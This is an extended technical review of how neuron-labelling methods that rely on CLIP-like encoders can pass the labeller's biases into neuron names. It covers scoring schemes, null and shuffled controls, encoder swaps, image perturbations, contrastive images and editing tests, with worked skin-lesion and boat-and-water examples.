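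The drop in accuracy on non-melanoma images is puzzling, though. If neuron 272 responds to red skin and favours "other", adding red should make the network choose "other" more often and so raise that accuracy. The drop may have occurred because the tint also reddened the lesions, and redness inside a lesion can be a sign of melanoma. Alternatively, neuron 272 may respond to something that usually comes with reddish skin. The test establishes that colour affects the decision, but it doesn't confirm the neuron's name. Confirming it would require reddening only the surrounding skin and measuring neuron 272's activation. One could also correlate the activation with the redness of the skin in each original photograph, which requires no labeller.

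#### Red in the labeller's own embeddings

In their later study, Dreyer and colleagues examined WhyLesion-CLIP itself. They trained a linear classifier on its image embeddings to separate melanoma from other lesions, using 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others from ISIC 2019. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. The researchers then doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum.

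| Images | Melanoma accuracy | Non-melanoma accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| Red added | 59.9% | 82.8% |

The direction of the effect makes sense here. Doubling the red value pushed the classifier towards "non-melanoma", so it missed more melanomas and raised fewer false alarms. But this is a drastic edit that also brightens the picture, and a similar change to blue or green would have helped show how much of the effect is specific to red.

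The study can't establish that WhyLesion-CLIP has a bias about red skin and passed it on to the labels of the VGG-16 neurons, because the study's classifier has two parts with different origins. The encoder represents redness, as any good image encoder should. The linear classifier learned from ISIC's diagnoses to count redness against melanoma. If red backgrounds are more common in ISIC's non-melanoma images, a classifier trained on almost any encoder could learn the same rule.

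Results from a second classifier in the study suggest that much of the problem lies in this last step. Dreyer and colleagues randomly shifted the embeddings along the direction that corresponds to redness during training, which made redness a less useful clue. With the same encoder, adding red to the test images then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. A classifier using this encoder therefore doesn't have to depend on red so heavily, though the encoder may still make red unusually easy to use, for example by giving it a large share of the embedding.

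One could test whether the encoder itself links red with benign lesions by leaving out the trained classifier and comparing WhyLesion-CLIP's scores for the word "melanoma" before and after adding red. Even a large drop wouldn't rule out ISIC as the source of the link, because the encoder learned from ISIC images too. Repeating the comparison with the original OpenCLIP model would show whether the link existed before the training on skin images.

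## Scoring labels and knowing which scores can expose the labeller

Papers that introduce a labelling method usually report a score for its labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that almost all such scores compare the neuron's activations on a set of images with a record of whether the label applies to each image. The activations come straight from the target network, so labeller bias enters through the record. A score can expose this bias only if the record comes from a source other than the labeller.

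CLIP-Dissect's own similarity score fails this requirement. CLIP supplies the second list, and the highest-scoring word becomes the label. An error that changes the label therefore also raises the wrong label's score, as happened with "boat" in the water example.

Asking people whether a label fits the neuron's top images adds an outside judgement, but Oikarinen and colleagues show that it measures only recall, the share of the images activating the neuron that contain the concept. In their example, a neuron activates on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, although "animal" also applies to the three images that don't activate the neuron.

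Top images also cover little of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the neurons of a ResNet-50 classifier to zero one at a time and measured how the output changed. The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses for a neuron accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so "snow" could get a perfect rating from people who saw only the top images.

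### Final-layer neurons with known names

Oikarinen and Weng compared concept lists by labelling final-layer neurons, whose correct labels are their class names. The full test, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, also covered other methods and probe sets. They measured each label's cosine similarity to the class name, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with mpnet, a separate sentence encoder.

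| Method | Probe set | Concept list | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden (annotated images) | Broden's annotations | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Hernandez and colleagues' method | ImageNet | None | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 20,000 common words | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
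| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Scoring labels with CLIP's text encoder makes the result depend on CLIP a second time. If CLIP places "boat" and "water" close together, it is more likely to confuse them during labelling, and the confusion then lowers the score less.

The effect on these averages seems small. CLIP's figures look better mainly because its scale starts higher, with even Network Dissection's labels getting 0.69. On both scales, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words is about a third of the way from Network Dissection to CLIP-Dissect with the class names. The two encoders' rankings differ only in the order of the two weakest methods. But averages can hide inflated scores for individual neurons, so the separate encoder is the safer choice.

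More seriously, the test covers the neurons whose concepts CLIP recognises best. ImageNet's class names are mostly nouns for the main subject of a photograph, which captions tend to mention. Many hidden neurons respond to textures, colours or parts of objects, so the result of 0.97 is weak evidence about them.

The class name is also what the neuron was trained to predict, and the neuron may respond to something else. If a classifier recognises polar bears largely by the snow, the test still counts "polar bear" as right and "snow" as wrong, so a labeller that relies on the same shortcut as the classifier would get a perfect score.

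Oikarinen and Weng also tested two methods on a scene classifier, using the same images and concept list. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name to 58% of 267 final-layer neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which relies on human annotations. The two methods also use different rules to match neurons with concepts, so this result doesn't show that CLIP judges images better than people do.

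### Scores from a second encoder

*Simulation scoring* uses a second model, the simulator, to predict a neuron's activations from its label. In the version from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the simulator is a contrastive encoder that estimates the probability that concept $t$ is present in image $x$:

$$P(t\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(a\,T(t)\cdot I(x)+ab\bigr)$$

$T$ and $I$ are its text and image encoders, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ are chosen so the estimated probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. The score is the correlation between these probabilities and the neuron's activations on 10,000 ImageNet images not used in the labelling.

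Linear Explanations, the labelling method from the same paper, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "pet". For these descriptions, the simulator adds up the weighted probabilities. One version of the method takes its concept judgements from a SigLIP model, ViT-L-16-384, and the simulator is a larger SigLIP model, SO400M-14-384.

Oikarinen and Weng say the labeller and the simulator should be different models, because a misunderstanding shared by both would still get a high score. Two SigLIP models are only partly independent. On ResNet-50, descriptions made with SigLIP scored 0.377 and those made from ImageNet's annotations scored 0.292. Oikarinen and Weng think SigLIP's similarity to the simulator probably helped, along with its larger concept list. SigLIP's advantage remained when they used a simulator from another model family, so the similarity can't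 be the whole explanation.

Bouanani and colleagues keep the two roles further apart by labelling neurons with a CLIP model and scoring the labels with SigLIP SO400M-14. Their formula applies $\sigma$ to the cosine similarity without the constants $a$ and $b$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, where $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line from 0.27 to 0.73, so the score is almost the same as the correlation with SigLIP's raw similarities. It therefore gives more weight to small differences among images that don't contain the concept, and isn't directly comparable with the scores for Linear Explanations.

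A second encoder exposes some of the labeller's faults better than others. In SCAM, handwritten notes misled a SigLIP model much less than a comparable OpenAI model, so a SigLIP simulator should reject many names that CLIP took from text on signs or packaging. It is much less likely to expose reliance on backgrounds or an inability to represent position, because SigLIP also learned from web captions and shares these faults.

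A wrong label can score highly even if the second encoder shares only part of the labeller's error. In the water example, suppose the second encoder wrongly detects a boat in half of the water scenes without one. The true correlation between the neuron and "boat" is 0.67, but the correlation measured with the second encoder is 0.84, far above the published averages. If that encoder detects water correctly, "water" scores 1.00, so it's worth scoring the runner-up words as well as the chosen label.

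### Measuring the neuron on generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label by giving it to an image generator. They typically generate 50 images per label, run them through the target network and compare the neuron's activations with those on ordinary photographs, the control images. One measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The other is the difference between the average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the control images:

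$$\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

The score comes from the target's activations, so no encoder has to judge whether an image contains the concept. For final-layer neurons in four classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. For hidden neurons in a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.95. INVERT, which chooses its labels from human annotations, averaged 0.96, but it has an advantage in this comparison because it selects labels by their AUC.

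CoSy can expose a name that CLIP took from text in the images. If CLIP names a neuron that responds to wooden crates "apple" because that word is stamped on them, the generator will produce images of apples, which shouldn't activate the neuron.

But CLIP is also used to produce the test images. Kopf and colleagues used a CLIP model to check which generator and prompt gave the most realistic pictures. The generator they chose, Stable Diffusion XL, processes its prompts with two CLIP text encoders, one from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP, so faults in how CLIP represents phrases can affect the pictures. For example, the label "a road without cars" may produce roads with cars. CLIP's image encoder isn't used to draw the pictures, so its tendency to read words in images doesn't affect how they are drawn.

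The generator's training data can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a neuron responds to snow but has the label "polar bear". If 90% of the generated polar bears stand on snow and 2% of the control images are snowy, the wrong label gets an AUC of about 0.94, almost the same as the average for CLIP-Dissect's labels on ResNet-50.

CoSy can also give a correct label a low score. Kopf and colleagues note that image generators struggle with abstract descriptions such as "white objects", which may partly explain the low scores of Hernandez and colleagues' method. For a neuron that responds to white areas, the name of a white object could therefore score higher than the correct label. CLIP also tends to favour object names, so CoSy may fail to expose this error.

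### Asking people about images across the whole range

Human raters can recognise a concept without relying on a contrastive encoder, but asking them about every image is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) estimates that checking one label for one neuron on 50,000 images would cost about $600, assuming three raters per image at 0.4 cents per judgement.

They reduced this to $2.16 by using only 180 images for each neuron and label. A random sample would contain few examples of a rare concept, so they mostly choose images that should have a large effect on the correlation. The probability of choosing an image is proportional to

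$$\lvert\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)\rvert$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c(x)$ is SigLIP's estimate of the concept's presence, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They mix in 20% uniform sampling and give less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen. This correction prevents the choice of images from systematically biasing the estimate, even if SigLIP is wrong.

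SigLIP's errors still make the estimate less precise. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average relative error from 68% to 9%. For concepts it recognised hardly better than chance, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%, so the method saves little money on those concepts.

#### When SigLIP outweighs the raters

The raters, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. The study combines their answers with a *prior*, an initial probability that the concept is present. The prior can be set to 5% for every image, in which case the probability rises to 66% if all three raters report the concept. The prior can also be SigLIP's own estimate. If that estimate is 1%, three positive answers raise it to only 27%, so a confident error by SigLIP can outweigh three correct raters.

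The main results use SigLIP's prior. The table compares them with results from the fixed prior, averaged over 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers.

| Method | Source of the labels | Correlation with the fixed prior | Correlation with SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | SigLIP | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Generative models that describe top images | 0.085 | 0.104 |
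| INVERT | Human annotations | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | A language model that runs experiments on the neuron | 0.072 | 0.113 |

Linear Explanations comes first with either prior, which *Beyond Top Activations* attributes to its use of the neuron's whole activation range. But its lead over CLIP-Dissect falls from 0.067 with SigLIP's prior to 0.016 with the fixed prior, and the smaller lead isn't statistically significant in either classifier. SigLIP's prior may favour labels that SigLIP helped to choose. It also reduces noise in the ratings, which should raise the scores of good labels from any source. Switching from the fixed prior to SigLIP's raised the score by 87% for Linear Explanations and 50% for CLIP-Dissect. Noise affects rare concepts more, so this difference doesn't prove that the prior favours SigLIP's labels, but it is a good reason to report results with the fixed prior as well.

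Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about automated scoring in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They found that SigLIP scoring and human ratings ranked the methods in a similar order, and took this as evidence that SigLIP scoring is reliable. But SigLIP also helped choose the images and supplied the prior for one set of human results. When every image was given the same prior instead, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second on ResNet-50.

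The 2026 study estimates that scoring with SigLIP alone has only about 15% more error than the human study. This estimate comes from ten neurons, with ImageNet labels as the correct answers, so it mostly covers concepts that SigLIP should recognise well. It doesn't show that SigLIP could replace people for a neuron that responds to an unusual texture or to an object's position.

### Sanity checks for the scoring formula

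A poor formula can give a misleading score even when the judgements are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of the concept labels, as if the description were too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds concept labels to images that shouldn't have them, as if the description were too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

Of the 18 measures tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, AUPRC and intersection over union. F1 and AUPRC combine precision with recall. Intersection over union is the number of images with both the concept and a high activation, divided by the number with at least one of them. Recall on top images failed, as did AUC and the difference between average activations. Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random images without correcting for the selection. The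 failures therefore include the usual human ratings of top images and both of CoSy's measures.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 500 of 50,000 images, exactly those that contain the concept, and 0 on the rest. Removing half of the concept labels lowers the difference between average activations on labelled and unlabelled images only from 1 to 0.995, but lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71. Adding the concept label to 500 other images instead leaves recall at 1 and lowers the correlation to 0.70.

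Neither check would detect a labeller that is consistently wrong. Both change the concept labels at random and measure whether the score changes, but they don't test whether the original labels were correct. If the labeller marks a boat in every water scene, the correlation for "boat" is 1.00 and drops to 0.67 when half of the labels are removed. Correlation therefore passes the check even though the neuron has the wrong name. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and treat the source of the concept labels as a separate choice.

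| Score | Source of the judgement | Labeller faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect's similarity score | The labeller | None reliably; a low score may point to a blind spot |
| Human rating of top images | People, for top images only | Names for things that aren't in the images, such as words read from packaging |
| Output-layer test with CLIP's text encoder | Class names, compared by a CLIP model | Large errors on common objects |
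| Output-layer test with a separate text encoder | Class names, compared by an unrelated model | The same errors, including confusions between words that CLIP places close together |
| Simulation with a second encoder | A related model | Faults that the second encoder doesn't share, often including typographic sensitivity |
| CoSy | The target's activations on generated images | Names whose pictures don't activate the neuron, but not shortcuts that the generator reproduces |
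| Human rating across the whole range, fixed prior | People, for images chosen with SigLIP's help | Shortcuts, written words and visible blind spots, if the probe set contains counterexamples |
| Human rating across the whole range, SigLIP's prior | People and a related model | The same faults, except where SigLIP is confidently wrong |

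## Testing a label with controls that separate the two networks

A score can show that a label fits badly, but rarely whether the labeller caused the mistake. A control can show this because it changes one part of the procedure, such as the activations, the labeller or the images, and keeps the rest the same. The controls that are easiest to run need only computing time, while the most informative ones need new images.

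### Labelling neurons that have nothing to name

A null run shuffles a neuron's activations among the probe images, labels the neuron again, and repeats both steps about a hundred times. The results show how high a meaningless label can score. They also show which names come from the labeller, the probe set and the concept list alone, and the words that keep appearing are the labeller's defaults.

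Some procedures are more likely than others to give shuffled neurons the same default names. In SemanticLens, the top images of a shuffled neuron are 30 random photographs. Their average embedding is close to that of the whole probe set, so most runs should return the same few words or no name at all. Correlation subtracts each word's average score, so its names should vary more. With WPMI, one has to reuse the real layer's correction for common words, because recalculating it from shuffled neurons would penalise the default names and hide them.

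A default word can still be the right name for a neuron. On ImageNet photographs the default might be "animal", and some neurons do respond to animals. But such a label should score well above the same word in the shuffled runs. Passing this test doesn't rule out a shortcut, because shuffling removes shared correlations along with shared features.

Even an untrained network responds to brightness, colours and edges, so its labels can easily score better than labels for shuffled activations. A stricter control gives the target network random weights and labels its neurons in the same way. If "underwater" is as common among those labels as among the trained network's, the labeller is probably applying the word to neurons that respond to blue.

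The best evidence that this matters comes from language models. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomly initialised Pythia models. In many settings, automatically generated explanations of the features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that training produced the features. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for CLIP labels of vision neurons.

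Bau and colleagues used a control that keeps all of a layer's information. They multiplied the activations of 256 neurons by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network could classify images as well as before, but Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts. One can run the same control on stored activations with CLIP as the labeller. If the mixtures get as many different, high-scoring names as the real neurons, the names describe the layer in general and give little information about single neurons.

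Evaluation scores need a null run too. When Dreyer and colleagues scored labels with artificial pictures, they also scored randomly chosen words. With a concept list from Network Dissection's image collection, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.49 in the last of ResNet50v2's four blocks and 0.508 in the second, so on their own they would have seemed about equally good in both. But random words scored 0.09 in the last block and 0.509 in the second. The scale runs from the worst word on the list to the best, so random words can score highly if all the words fit about equally badly.

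### Changing the labeller

The next control replaces the encoder but keeps the same activations, probe set, concept list and matching rule. The new encoder should differ in its training data and method, not just in size. For example, one could compare an original OpenAI CLIP model with a SigLIP model and with DreamLIP, which was trained on more detailed captions.

Dreyer and colleagues compared three encoders on five ImageNet classifiers, using three concept lists. Two of the encoders, one from OpenAI and one trained on the public LAION collection, have the same architecture, so a difference between them should mostly reflect their training. The table gives average label scores with and without a prompt template.

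| Encoder | SemanticLens, no template | SemanticLens, template | CLIP-Dissect, no template | CLIP-Dissect, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-OpenAI | 0.454 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| CLIP-LAION | 0.435 | 0.491 | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| Mobile-CLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

The paper concludes that CLIP-LAION did worse than the other two encoders with both SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect. That holds for SemanticLens, but with CLIP-Dissect and a template, CLIP-LAION scored slightly above Mobile-CLIP, and all the differences for CLIP-Dissect are smaller than the standard errors. The best encoder also differed between the two methods.

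The ranking of encoders can also depend on the settings. With CLIP-Dissect on ResNets, CLIP-LAION and Mobile-CLIP did best with about 15 top images per neuron and got worse with more, while CLIP-OpenAI kept improving up to 50. A user who changes the encoder and gets a different name should therefore try more than one number of top images before concluding that the encoder caused the difference.

Counting changed names exaggerates disagreement, because "boat" and "ship" count as different. The old name's rank in the new encoder's list is a better measure. If "boat" drops to third place behind "ship" and "ferry", the two labellers broadly agree. If it drops to 400th place, at least one of them is wrong, or each has named a different part of what the neuron responds to. The ranks don't show which labeller is right, and both may be wrong even when they agree, because the encoders may share errors.

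### Labelling without an encoder

Human annotations provide a more independent comparison, if someone has annotated suitable images. Network Dissection uses images in which people have outlined each object, part or material. For neuron $k$, it finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The regions above the threshold form a mask $M_k(x)$, enlarged to the size of the image, and the annotators' outline of concept $c$ forms another mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is their intersection over union:

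$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

Unlike an encoder that scores whole images, a pixel-level method can separate a boat from the water around it even if they always appear together, because the two occupy different pixels.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because the threshold of 0.04 is very low and unexplained, and because even the best examples shown reach only 0.30. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by noting that other thresholds change how many neurons count as detectors, but not how the networks rank.

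Low scores also come partly from the formula. The neuron's mask covers only 0.5% of the total area. If water covers 10% of the area, a neuron whose mask lies entirely on water scores 0.5/10 = 0.05. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area can't reach 0.04.

The same arithmetic favours labels for small objects. Suppose boats cover 1% of the area and a fifth of the water neuron's mask spills onto them because activation maps are coarse. "Boat" then scores 0.1/1.4 = 0.07 and "water" scores 0.4/10.1 = 0.04, so Network Dissection names the neuron "boat" without using CLIP. When Network Dissection and CLIP disagree, the error may therefore come from Network Dissection.

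#### Using image labels instead of outlines

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, removed the need for outlines. Their method, INVERT, only needs to know whether each image contains the concept. If $N_1$ images contain it and $N_0$ don't, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c)=\frac{1}{N_0N_1}\sum_{x:\,c(x)=0}\;\sum_{y:\,c(y)=1}\mathbf 1[f(x)<f(y)]$$

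The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the image with the concept activates the neuron more and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs in which it does.

INVERT can also combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One ResNet-18 neuron got an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which applies to 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a description that covered at least 1% of the images, the best one had an AUC of 0.82. A narrow description can score better simply because it leaves out images that activate the neuron less strongly.

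INVERT correctly named 73% to 87% of neurons in the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers, where the right names are known, while Network Dissection correctly named about 19%. The comparison favors INVERT because these neurons output one number per image and Network Dissection needs an activation map. Both methods were at least 95% accurate on two networks that produce such maps.

INVERT includes a significance test, which relies on the AUC being equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic for comparing two groups. The test is useful for rejecting a name proposed in advance, but much less useful for judging the best of many names. A neuron unrelated to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes or the 473 broader categories that the researchers added would still pass the test for about 74 of them at the usual 5% level. Running INVERT on shuffled activations would show how high the best AUC gets by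 chance.

#### The cost of a fixed vocabulary

Annotations limit the names a neuron can be given. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the water neuron puts 89% of pairs in the right order for "boat" and 100% for "water". If the annotators marked only the main object in each image, as in ImageNet, "water" isn't available. "Boat" then has the highest score, with an AUC of 0.89, and passes the significance test.

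A labeller's vocabulary matters most in early layers. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Network Dissection's names described the regions that most activated each neuron. Among neurons that people could interpret, the names fitted 37% of the time in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the last. Names that people had written fitted 82% and 91% of the time. Bau and colleagues attribute the result for the first layer to the small number of colours and textures in their annotations.

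Whether an annotation-based method outscores CLIP-based ones can depend on the quality of its annotations. In Dreyer and colleagues' study, INVERT scored 0.80 on the last block of ResNet50v2 with ImageNet's class labels, ahead of SemanticLens at 0.75 and CLIP-Dissect at 0.71. With a set of annotated objects and their parts, INVERT scored 0.28, while the two CLIP methods scored 0.49 and 0.45. INVERT or Network Dissection is a good check on a CLIP label only if the annotations include both that label and its most likely alternatives.

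### Disturbing the images

A reliable name should stay the same when the probe images change in ways a person would hardly notice. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) were the first to test this systematically, in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*. They added random noise to the probe images and labelled the neurons of a scene classifier again. The noise was invisible at a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

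In the last convolutional layer, it changed 29% of the descriptions from Hernandez and colleagues' method but only 6% of Network Dissection's names. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 42% and 18%. Labels in earlier layers were more stable.

Noise doesn't alter the human outlines, so any change in a Network Dissection name must come from the target's activations. Hernandez and colleagues' method also passes the noisy images to a network that writes the description, so its descriptions can change because of either network. The difference between 29% and 6% suggests that the describing network adds instability. But the difference doesn't isolate that network's effect, because Network Dissection picks a word from a list while the other method writes free text. Srivastava and colleagues counted the free text as changed if its similarity to the old text fell below a threshold.

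Neither method uses CLIP, and no later study seems to have repeated the test with a CLIP labeller. It would be easy to do. One disturbs the images and labels the neuron twice:

1. Give the disturbed images to CLIP and keep the original activations. If the name changes, the labeller's scores are unstable.
2. Give the disturbed images to the target network and keep CLIP's original scores. If the name changes, the neuron's activations have moved.

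With SemanticLens, the first run should use the original top images and crops, and the second should use the original versions of whichever images now activate the neuron most. Besides noise, one can try slight blurring, compression, a small colour shift or mirroring, though mirroring is a poor choice if the images contain writing.

A neuron's name may change because another word scored almost as high, so it helps to compare the scores before drawing conclusions from the change. A name that stays the same is weak evidence against labeller bias, since a labeller that relies on snow to recognise polar bears will still do so when the photograph is slightly blurred.

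Srivastava and colleagues also designed changes to the probe images to mislead the labelling method. When they changed fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, Network Dissection gave different names to over 80% of the neurons in higher layers. In one case, a neuron's label changed from "bus" to "bed". An auditor should therefore not rely on a probe set supplied by the company whose network they are examining.

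### Adding contrasting images

The controls so far use images that someone happened to collect. Telling "carton" from "cat" requires images of a cat without a carton. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP), by Bouanani and colleagues, searches the probe set for such images and uses them to form the label.

For each of a neuron's top images, CSP finds the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. Similarity here means the cosine between CLIP embeddings. If $u$ is the embedding of the top image and $v$ that of its contrasting partner, both of length 1, CSP replaces $u$ with

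$$u-\gamma\,(u\cdot v)\,v$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction. At $\gamma=1$, the subtraction removes all of $u$'s component along $v$. The method then adds up the results for all top images, weighted by the neuron's activation, and picks the word closest to the total.

In an invented example, a photograph of a cat in a carton scores 0.29 for "cat" and 0.27 for "carton". Its partner, a photograph of a cat on a rug, scores 0.28 and 0.16, and the cosine between the two photographs is 0.8. After full subtraction, "cat" scores 0.29 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.07 and "carton" scores 0.27 − 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.14, so "carton" now scores higher.

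Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on 200 neurons in each of four targets: two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. To score each label, they generated pictures of it and divided the neuron's average activation on them by its highest activation on the probe set. For ResNet-50, this ratio was 34.4% for CSP, 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens. Across all targets and concept lists, CSP scored on average 14% higher than SemanticLens and 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect, in relative terms.

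One of CSP's successes closely resembles the boat and water case. The other methods named a sparse-autoencoder feature "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all its top images showed a spider in a web. CSP named it "spider web". The contrasting images showed insects and spiders without webs, and the feature's fifth-highest image showed a web without a spider.

But the subtraction can also remove what the neuron responds to. For an elephant feature, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting them removed much of the general idea of an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

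#### The skin-lesion case

This problem was much worse on skin images. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features of WhyLesion-CLIP and scored the labels by simulation with another dermatology encoder, DermLIP. They started with a basic concept list that included the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019, then added phrases that GPT-5.2 proposed after comparing top images with contrasting ones.

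| Method | Correlation, basic list | Correlation, added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| CSP, $\gamma=1$ | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| CSP, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.253 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.185 |

With the basic list, CSP at its default setting did worst. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the images, since the average cosine between top and contrasting images was 0.96. At that value, full subtraction removes 92% of an embedding's squared length, so small accidental differences can determine the name. CSP with $\gamma=0.5$ did best with the added phrases, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is only about one standard error. There is also no established way to choose $\gamma$ in advance, and picking the value that scores best on the same neurons would overstate the method's performance.

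Some individual names did improve. Several methods called one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographer took the picture. The contrasting images were close-ups of the same kind, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

WhyLesion-CLIP was both the target and the labeller in this experiment, so the results can show that contrasting images make a name more specific, but they can't reveal errors that the encoder makes in both roles. The researchers acknowledge that CSP inherits the encoder's blind spots. If CLIP barely distinguishes two images, CSP can't use it to identify how they differ.

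#### Which contrasting images to use

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) found that similar images can make poor contrasts. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues showed images with high and low activation to GPT-4.1, had it describe the difference, and tested how well the description predicted whether held-out images activated the feature. Chance level on this test is an F1 of 50%.

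With random low-activation images as contrasts, F1 was 65.9% on computer-generated faces, 68.4% on tissue slides and 69.6% on satellite images. With nearest neighbours as contrasts, it was between 58.6% and 64.1%, lower on every dataset than with no contrasts. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the concept are rare. A near neighbour usually differs in several other ways, and a describing model may describe the wrong difference.

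This doesn't directly contradict the CSP results, because the two studies chose neighbours differently and CSP subtracts embeddings instead of asking a model to describe a difference. But it does mean a person should look at the contrasting images before trusting them. The top images need checking too. Meissen and colleagues note that a feature for pale tissue, for example, may respond most strongly to empty slides.

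### Editing the concept in and out

Editing gives the most direct answer, because one can change the named thing and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged. Suppose CLIP has named a neuron "boat". One takes photographs of boats on water and makes three more versions of each: without the boat, with the boat on a trailer on dry land, and with neither boat nor water. Invented results might look like this:

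| Image | Mean activation | CLIP's score for "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 5.0 | 0.29 |
| Water alone | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The neuron's label should be "water". Removing the water lowers the activation from 5.0 to 0.4 (92%), while removing the boat lowers it only to 4.7 (6%). Adding water to a picture with neither raises the activation by 4.4, while adding a boat raises it by 0.1.

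CLIP's scores help to explain the mistake. CLIP recognises the boat on the trailer, but it also gives water alone a score of 0.25 for "boat", much closer to its scores for real boats than to the 0.15 it gives images with neither boat nor water. This error is systematic because it occurs where the neuron's activation is high.

The error would be hard to see with an ordinary probe set. If 10% of the images show boats on water, 10% water alone, 1% boats on land and 79% neither, the correlation between the neuron and CLIP's "boat" score is 0.96, ignoring variation within each group. With equal numbers of the four kinds, it is 0.52. The label "boat" looks excellent on the ordinary set mainly because that set has few boats on land.

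A test of a label needs to remove the named concept as well as present it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) check candidate names in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* by measuring an activation rate for each. For one ResNet-18 neuron, "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26 and "curly dense coat" 0.98, although both names came from images that strongly activated it. This is a good way to reject a bad candidate. But if the test pictures of boats all show them on water, "boat" would also get a high rate for a neuron that responds to water.

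#### Errors from the editing tool

An editing tool can leave traces, such as a smooth patch where the boat was, and the neuron may respond to those. It can also leave part of the concept behind, such as the boat's reflection, or make unintended changes. For example, a tool trained on web images may replace water with a beach, because boats on land are often on beaches.

Control edits help to detect activation changes caused by the editing itself. In a photograph of a boat on a lake, one can remove a patch of sky the size of the boat, or cut out the boat and paste it back. If either edit changes the activation by more than a little, the main result isn't reliable. A few dozen real photographs of empty lakes and of boats in car parks provide a check without any editing.

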